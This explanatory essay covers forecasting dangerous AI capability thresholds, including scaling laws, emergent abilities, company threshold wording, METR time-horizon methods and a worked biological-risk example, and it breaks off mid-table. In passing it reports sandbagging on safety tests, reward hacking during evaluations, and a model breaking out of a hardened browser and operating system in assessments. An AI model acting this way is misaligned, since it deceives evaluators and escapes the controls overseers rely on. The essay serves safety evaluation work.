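# Forecasting Dangerous AI Capability Thresholds from Past Trends

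## What a threshold effect is and why it is hard to see in advance

A threshold effect is an abrupt change in what an AI system can do, or in the consequences of what it can do, while the inputs to the system change smoothly. For example, a developer might train a series of models, each somewhat larger than the last, and find that they all fail at a task until one succeeds. Some abilities that could arrive this way are dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers and regulators therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Safeguards take time to build, so both groups want to know in advance when a model will reach a threshold.

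### How developers make and measure a language model

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that produces text. Developers train it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network works through a very large body of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the result as a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence this simple process creates.

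Researchers judge pretraining by the loss, the average error of the model when it predicts the next piece of text. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically (as a geometric mean) gave the right token a probability of 37%, and at a loss of 0.76 the figure is 47%. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity.

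Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Training the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other result, to compute, model size or the amount of data. The simplest form is a power law, L = a × C^(−b), where L is loss, C is compute, and researchers fit a and b to past training runs. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the loss by 0.89. Such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, as long as developers increase model size and data together with compute.

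Loss falls smoothly because it averages over an enormous number of predictions that draw on different skills. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this with the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task makes up a tiny share of a model's predictions. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the model goes from hopeless to perfect on those tokens, with its loss on them dropping from 5 to 0. The overall loss then falls by only 0.00005, too little to notice on a chart. This explains how the loss curve can stay smooth while one skill improves suddenly, but not when or why a particular skill does so.

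Models also improve without more compute, because data and training methods get better. Forecasters therefore often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains in efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated these gains by training small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and better model design had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a run in 2025 matched a 2019 run with about 44 times the compute. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the figures may not apply at commercial scale.

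The second stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls results from mid-2023 that made OpenAI confident it could scale up this training and so unlock pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. The method has helped most with coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is less well defined, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026).

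Kaplan (2026), writing from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed the gain in capability score from 127 to 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

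Testers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what a finished model can do. A benchmark score is an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for the ability of interest. It depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or repeated attempts. Testers often wrap the model in a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses this word for the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls external tools and keeps track of the state of the task, so that no person has to steer each step.

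Elicitation makes forecasting harder because a technique that looks useless on small models may work on large ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects several cases. Prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only when training compute reached about 10²³ operations. Further training on written instructions hurt models trained with 7 × 10²¹ operations or fewer and helped those trained with 10²³, although other researchers soon got the benefit from smaller models of a different design.

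### Four kinds of threshold effect

Sudden changes in AI have at least four different sources, and they call for different forecasts.

A test score can jump because of how testers grade the answers. On a benchmark with ten-digit answers and no partial credit, a model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, scores 0.1%. A model that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores 35%. The underlying skill grew steadily, and partial credit would have shown that growth.

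A model can also learn a skill abruptly, so that even a fine-grained measure shows a sharp turn. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on certain tasks the ability appeared only after pretraining loss fell below a specific value, whether or not the metric was continuous. Researchers have seen similar behaviour, called "grokking", within single training runs on algorithmic tasks.

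Sometimes a skill grows smoothly and only its consequences jump, because it passes the level at which it changes outcomes. According to overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki's figures in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and later below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

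Lastly, AI can speed up AI research, which changes the trend itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

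### Where the question came from

The modern form of the problem dates from February 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic called it paradoxical that developers could predict a large model's loss before training it but not its specific abilities. Their clearest example was adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and language understanding. Its versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing would give 25%, and the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. These skills are harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful ones might also be absent from small models and hard to anticipate in large ones.

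Four months later Wei and colleagues gave the definition that most later work has argued over. They call an ability emergent when large models have it and small models lack it, which they take to mean that nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They knew that scoring could create the appearance of a jump. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved with scale even in small models whose official scores stayed close to chance. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise. They also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the lack of partial credit is a less natural explanation.

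A follow-up study found that more continuous metrics turned some of the jumps into gradual improvement, but other studies have questioned how general that finding is. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) recount this dispute in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They also object to the word "emergence", which in complexity science means that a system has come to allow a new and simpler description, whether or not the change is abrupt. Their objection seems fair, but renaming the phenomenon would not give developers any more warning of it.

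Forecasting capability thresholds became a practical concern in September 2023, when Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to the capabilities of its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers use such frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers who make this kind of commitment need advance warning, because a company that discovers such an ability in a finished model must either hold the model back while it builds the safeguards or break its commitment. Holding the model back can lose the company business to competitors.

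### Why a trend may not reach as far as the threshold

The threshold usually lies beyond the range of the data behind a trend, and often nobody knows where it falls on the scale being measured.

OpenAI's loss figures show why it is hard to predict both when a model will reach a threshold and what it will be able to do there. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's published losses and finds a decline of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take roughly five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. The range is this wide even though OpenAI can measure the loss precisely. Even a perfect forecast of the loss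 would not show which abilities a model at 0.70 will have, or whether any of them is dangerous.

Another weakness of the scales is that equal steps on them need not be equal steps in ability, as the essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* explains. A capability index, a single score estimated statistically from results on many tests, resembles IQ in that modelling assumptions set the size of its intervals. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as a rise from 85 to 100. A forecaster who knows that a model gained ten points last year therefore cannot assume that the next ten will bring a similar change in what the model can do.

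Forecasting is harder when current models cannot do the task at all. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already performs at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks that it cannot yet perform. Its evidence includes a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng showing what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, all of which became central within a decade. A new ability may also appear without developers aiming for it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its models' progress in robotics came from general scaling, without a concerted effort to improve that skill.

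Erdil instead reasons from the resources of the human brain and of evolution. This approach gives at least a 10% probability of human-level AI by 2030, assuming that the possibilities are spread evenly across some fifteen orders of magnitude of computation. It is a reasonable way to avoid complacency, but it is too coarse to help a developer predict which model will first be able to help with a weapon.

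A score stuck at chance is weak evidence about whether more compute will produce a skill. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 did no better than guessing in one standard setting at 3 × 10²³ training operations, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the compute and without the significant design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed. The scale at which a skill appears also varies between models. Performance on simple arithmetic rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations in GPT-3 and at 10²³ in LaMDA, another Google model, and better training data can reduce the compute needed.

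These obstacles determine the order of the forecaster's work. The forecaster first defines the threshold precisely enough for a test to show whether a model has crossed it. The next step is to build a measure of capability that stays comparable across generations of models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is becoming more difficult. The forecaster then fits a trend to the measure, estimates when it will cross the threshold, and checks whether the latest models show a real change of pace or only noise. Another method is to predict test scores from training loss and compute. Either method can miss a skill that appears suddenly, so the forecaster also needs to understand why that happens and to look for traces of the skill in models that still fail the test. The forecaster must then judge when the measured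 skill becomes dangerous in practice. The errors of earlier forecasts help to set the safety margin, and therefore the alert level, which is the score, below the threshold, at which preparation or closer testing begins.

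## Stating the threshold so that it can be forecast

Suppose two people forecast when an AI system will first "substantially help a novice make a biological weapon". One says 2027 and the other says 2030. They may later disagree about who was right, because one counts a model that explains a laboratory protocol and the other counts only a model whose users succeed in the laboratory. A well-worded threshold would let them settle the question with a result they can both look up. Most published thresholds do not, usually because they describe the harm without specifying what to measure.

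### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on training compute, capability and risk. The European Union's AI Act contains a compute threshold, with stricter duties for general-purpose models trained on more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute thresholds are the easiest to forecast, because developers plan the compute for a run before starting it. But they are also the weakest guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use them only as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny. They also become a weaker guide over time. If the 44-fold efficiency gain that Patel and Han measured on small models held at commercial scale, a run of 10²⁵ operations in 2025 would match a 2019 run of 4.4 × 10²⁶.

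A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. An AI equivalent would cap how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of, say, a cyberattack that causes a stated amount of damage. Risk matters most, but estimates of it are unreliable and can rarely be checked against events. If one forecaster puts the risk of an attack at 1% a year and another at 5%, five years without an attack are likely under either estimate (95% and 77%).

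Capability is a better indicator of danger than compute, and testers can measure it more reliably than risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds for decisions.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a risk threshold could inform a capability threshold. Let N be the number of groups that attempt an attack each year and p the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then N × p. If ten groups try each year and a model raises p from 0.1% to 1%, the expected rate rises from one successful attack a century to one a decade. A regulator willing to tolerate one every fifty years would set the capability threshold at p = 0.02 / 10, or 0.2%. If only one group tried each year, the threshold would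 be 2%. Capability tests help estimate only p, so a risk forecast based on a correct capability forecast can still be wrong if the estimate of N is wrong.

### How companies word their thresholds

The table lists the biological and cyber thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

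| Threshold | What the AI system makes possible | Baseline for comparison | Words open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons | None stated | "significantly help", "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team does work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 | "functionally substitute" |
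| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Novices with a basic relevant background create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | An expert develops a novel threat, or the model completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | None stated | "highly dangerous", "enable" |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations | None stated | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
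| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | The model develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | None stated | "many hardened real-world critical systems", "novel" |

Anthropic sets no cyber threshold, so there is no line of its own to forecast in that domain.

Without a fixed baseline, the measured help from a new model shrinks as older AI tools come into ordinary use, and a very dangerous model could look like a small improvement. OpenAI avoids this by measuring help to novices against a 2021 baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most carefully specified of the six. Its footnotes describe the team (millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes) and the harm (comparable to COVID-19 or worse). But nobody will run that project as a test, so even forecasters who agree on the wording could have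 no result to check their forecasts against.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, face the same difficulty with a threshold for AI that rapidly improves AI. They define "rapidly" as, for example, within one year, "little compute" as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, and "little human assistance" as a handful of people with generic technical skills. These definitions remove most arguments about what the threshold means. However, checking directly whether AI has met the full threshold would still require letting AI agents reach catastrophic capabilities, and they describe their thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action.

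OpenAI's cyber thresholds have a different problem, the scope of their wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, calls the High level vague and points out that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, announced that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tried it on 20 recent ones in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Astra found and used two zero-days during that test. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke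 out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

Two forecasters could disagree about whether this evidence meets the threshold, which requires exploits in "many" critical systems. A browser and an operating system are among the most heavily defended kinds of software, but they are only two kinds. OpenAI's decision seems reasonable as a precaution, though a sceptic could read its announcement and still doubt that the threshold had been crossed.

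Forecasters can avoid the argument by predicting what the company will announce. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's 2025 blog post, lists such questions from forecasting platforms, including whether OpenAI would report a model at High or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by the end of that year (65%). These questions usually resolve without dispute, but they measure a decision by a company that may be cautious or may have commercial reasons to wait. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, saying that such tests might miss emerging risks or be too conservative and that its most accurate tests changed often. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer now make the final judgement on each risk assessment. This may well be better for safety, but it means that an outsider has to forecast those two people's judgement.

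A threshold's wording can also change before the forecast resolves. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By May 2026 it had rewritten its policy and revised the threshold for novel weapons again, so a forecast about the 2025 threshold may now be impossible to resolve. OpenAI also plans changes, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A forecaster should therefore quote the threshold's wording, with its version number, instead of referring to "Critical" or "High".

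### A worked example: "substantially helps a novice"

Turning this phrase into a measurable statement takes five decisions, and each of them leaves something out.

The forecaster starts by choosing a harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One example is a small group without specialists using a known biological agent to kill thousands. Choosing this harm already excludes chemical weapons, attacks by trained scientists and attacks that kill dozens.

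The next step is to identify the task that now holds such a group back. AI help with a step that people can already manage adds little danger, even if it looks impressive in a test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Anthropic's models could design DNA fragments that either assembled into viruses or evaded suppliers' screening, but not both. Whether a model can do both would be a clear yes-or-no indicator, but *AI and Biological Risk* judges that AI adds little new risk at this step because the legal duties to screen orders are weak. Practical laboratory skill is a better candidate, especially knowing why an experiment has failed, which specialists often learn by doing. A threshold based on this skill would not measure planning, acquiring materials or releasing the agent.

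The third decision is which indicator to use. The Virology Capabilities Test asks multiple-choice questions about faults in complex laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on it, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions within their own fields. The test is useful for following a trend because it is cheap enough to run on every new model, but it measures what the model knows, not what a novice can do with the answers. A more direct indicator is the share of novices who complete a laboratory task with the model's help, using a harmless virus as a stand-in for the real agent. This is still an imperfect measure, because volunteers in a supervised laboratory differ from a determined group working in secret, and the stand-in may be easier or harder to work with than the real agent.

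There is some evidence for where to set the level on that indicator. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) to imagine AI that could help 10% of non-experts synthesise influenza, produce plausible attack plans and help non-experts acquire dual-use DNA 90% of the time. In that scenario, the biologists' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe (more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage) rose from 0.3% to 2.3%, and the superforecasters' rose from 0.38% to 3%. Both increases are nearly eightfold, which gives some reason to draw a line at 10%. However, the estimates are opinions, and they concern three abilities together and a larger disaster than the one in this example.

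The threshold must also be reachable. Anthropic once set a threshold at five times the score of a comparison group that had scored 25%. The research group Epoch AI noted that this works out to 125%, which is impossible unless the scale runs past 100. Stating the threshold as a difference in percentage points avoids the problem.

The last decision is which tools the model has during testing, how many attempts and how much time and money its users get, and whether its safeguards are on. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra come from a version with special access for defensive work, not the default product. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round Astra's cyber safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests, so a capability test with the safeguards on would mostly measure the safeguards. Testing with them off shows what someone who stole the model might get from it, but overstates what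 an ordinary user can obtain.

The threshold statement should also give the number of participants. If 40 people use the model and the threshold is four successes, a model with a true success rate of 5% would still reach it in 14% of trials, and a model with a true rate of exactly 10% would miss it in 42%. Larger groups nearly eliminate the first error, but a model exactly at the threshold would still miss it about half the time, so the statement should refer to the observed result.

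Together, these decisions give a statement such as the following:

By December 31, 2028, an independent body will publish a trial comparing people who use a general-purpose AI model, with its refusals switched off, with people who use the internet without AI. Each group will have at least 200 people, all with science degrees and no experience of virology laboratories. The share who complete the stand-in task within eight weeks will be at least 10 percentage points higher in the AI group.

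Two forecasters who disagreed about this statement could settle it from one published table. But they also have to predict whether anyone will pay for the trial, because without a trial the statement will be false even if many models are dangerous. They could make the forecast conditional on the trial taking place, but then they would learn nothing if it didn't. Speed is also a problem, since a trial of this size takes months and OpenAI moved Astra from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold" in 25 days. Between trials, forecasters have to rely on cheaper tests.

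How those cheaper tests are scored affects how soon anyone notices a crossing. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated testers who cannot afford a full evaluation and drop the hardest tasks first. The simulation compared a weighted share of tasks solved with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Under tight budgets, testers using the weighted share noticed the crossing late and sometimes never, because even a very capable model cannot get a high score without the hard tasks. The time horizon showed no such lags, since testers can still estimate where success would fall to 50% from a curve fitted to the easier tasks. The simulation somewhat favours this result because its models follow the kind of curve that the method fits, all with the same slope, whereas Bova found that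 the slopes of real models vary considerably. Share-of-tasks scoring is nevertheless common. Bova notes that Phuong and colleagues, who tested Google DeepMind's models in 2024, set their critical thresholds that way.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Suppose that making a certain weapon requires a particular laboratory skill, and that a novice could get this skill only from the model. If the model fails easy questions about the skill, it cannot teach it, and testers can rule the danger out for the time being. If the model passes, it has met only one of the many conditions for the danger to be real.

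Some invented probabilities show how unequal the two results are. A tester starts by giving a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the easy test 98% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.29,

so a pass moves the tester only from 20% to 29%, while a failure brings the figure down to about 1%. Now take a hard test, which a dangerous model passes 60% of the time and a harmless one 5%. A pass raises the probability to 75%, but a failure still leaves nearly 10%. Developers therefore need easy tests to rule danger out and hard ones to rule it in.

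Easy tests become less informative as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said that it could no longer clearly rule out the novice-weapons threshold as it had for every earlier model. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *AI and Biological Risk* observes that this is not a claim that the model could not. Anthropic (2026) reports that it has also become less confident in ruling out its threshold for AI-driven research. Developers may be unable to rule out a crossing before they can demonstrate one, so a forecast should specify which of these two dates it means.

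Failing a test rules out danger only if the test measured the model's full ability. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. A model may also do worse in a safety test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. Where OpenAI cannot overcome this, it proposes using a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. If the weapon can be built without the tested skill, failing the test is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

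### Whether there is a scale to draw the line on

Some critics reject the idea of AI thresholds because they see no single scale of AI ability on which to place them. In people, scores on very different mental tests correlate, so a few scores help predict the rest. But AI has acquired its abilities in an order that nobody expected from human or animal development. It mastered chess long before it could hold a conversation, and models that passed professional exams miscounted the letters in a word. These critics argue that a phrase like "expert-level AI" doesn't name a definite point, and that waiting for a model to reach it gives a false sense of security.

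The objection is sound against thresholds defined by general levels of intelligence, but it does not apply to a threshold tied to one task. We can judge whether the statement about novices in a laboratory is true without deciding how intelligent the model is. A developer can set a separate threshold of this kind for each feared harm, and models may cross them in any order.

The same difficulty arises when a forecaster has no trend for the dangerous task and borrows one from another field. *AI and Biological Risk* does this for AI that helps experts develop novel weapons. The post assumes that such help becomes plausible once AI can complete complex eight-hour tasks fairly reliably, and uses the trend in software engineering to forecast that AI will reach this threshold in late 2026. Its author calls measures from other fields very weak proxies at best, and the calculation does not show that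 the ability to complete eight-hour programming tasks corresponds to any particular skill in virology.

The trend in a general measure of ability is more useful for forecasting a specific dangerous ability when the two are strongly correlated across models. Abilities do tend to rise together, since more compute and better data improve most skills at once. But a strong correlation also makes several dangerous abilities more likely to arrive at about the same time, so a lesser one is less likely to appear first as a warning.

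## Building a measure of capability that can be extended over time

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of AI progress. Early models fail almost every task, so their scores stay near zero (or near chance on a multiple-choice test) and do not show which model is closest to succeeding. Scores then climb quickly until the benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models solve nearly every task and their scores no longer distinguish them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, observe that AI systems saturate new benchmarks year after year. One reason is how developers choose tasks. METR (2026) says that most benchmark developers, itself included, write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years.

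Even when ability rises steadily, extending a straight line through past test scores can give bad forecasts, as an invented example shows. The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that a model's score on a test is logistic(ability − difficulty), and that the best model's ability starts four units below the test's difficulty and rises by exactly two units a year. The yearly scores are then 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A straight line through the first two scores gives a forecast of 22% for the third year, less than half the actual score. A line through the second and third scores gives 126% for the fifth year, which is impossible.

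Converting each score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), straightens this curve but magnifies errors near 0% and 100%. On a 200-question test, two more correct answers raise the log-odds by 0.04 when the score goes from 50% to 51%, and by 0.70 when it goes from 98% to 99%. Two faulty questions at the top of the scale would therefore look like four months of progress.

A trend that runs for many years therefore needs a scale that stays the same when testers replace the tests. AI forecasting mostly uses two such scales, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both draw on item response theory, a statistical method used in many school exams, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student from one table of right and wrong answers. The two scales differ mainly in their units. The time horizon is measured in minutes or hours of human work, and the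 index is measured in points that have no meaning outside it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Its January 2026 suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can check.

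To time the tasks, METR hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. The arithmetic mean would be two and a half hours, and using it throughout would raise METR's average times by about 25%. METR relies on an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no valid human timing.

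METR then uses a small separate set of tasks to choose a harness for the model, and runs the model with it about six to eight times on every task in the suite. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures:

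P(success) = logistic(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by b. METR picks the h and b that make the observed results most probable. It gives each task a weight of one over the square root of the size of its family, meaning the group of similar tasks it belongs to, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

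In January 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. With an illustrative b of 0.6, the model's chance on a two-hour task would be logistic(0.6 × log₂(320/120)), or 70%, and its chance on a 16-hour task would be 28%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. Since the log-odds of 80% are ln 4, or 1.386,

t = h × 2^(−1.386 / b) = 320 × 2^(−2.31) ≈ 65 minutes.

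The 80% horizon depends heavily on b. It would be 29 minutes if b were 0.4 and 96 minutes if b were 0.8. METR found in a March 2026 research note that reasonable alternative curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. This uncertainty matters for dangerous capabilities because an attacker may need much better than even odds of success. A 99% horizon would be even harder to measure. METR estimates that it would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

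A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with that horizon succeeds on about half its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested for this pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the system always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running a model more often on the same tasks therefore adds little information, and more precise horizons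 require more tasks.

The human times also have to be relevant to the ability being forecast. When METR applied the method to other kinds of work, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some domains, human time is a poor guide to difficulty. OpenAI found no correlation between the price paid for a freelance software job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, and a model's success at it. A forecaster studying virology laboratory skills would have to collect human times for that field and check that they predict which tasks models fail.

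### Which readings hold up

METR's first suite, published in March 2025, had 170 tasks. On those tasks, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 onwards. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the January 2026 revision, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, and METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

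The main purpose of the revision was to extend the scale upward. It raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the interval was wide again three weeks later, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). On May 8, 2026, METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

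Saturation causes this because h is the task length at which success falls to 50%, and no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, that point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and its position depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR tested this by replacing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success in the data for Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it stayed above 50% up to longer task lengths.

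A handful of tasks can also change a model's measured horizon. Without the tasks that METR has published, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to just over seven, while those of most other models change by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from five research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. The model seems to be particularly good at optimisation problems like these five.

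Errors in the human times are harder to detect. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. With this much noise, many of the tasks listed as longest probably have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Leaving out failed attempts creates a bias in the opposite direction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes METR's acknowledgment that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are. For example, if two people finish in three hours and a third gives up after eight, METR records three hours.

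In November 2026, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons with failed attempts and uncertain human times included (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). The table compares these results with METR's own estimates from March.

| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizons | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | METR |
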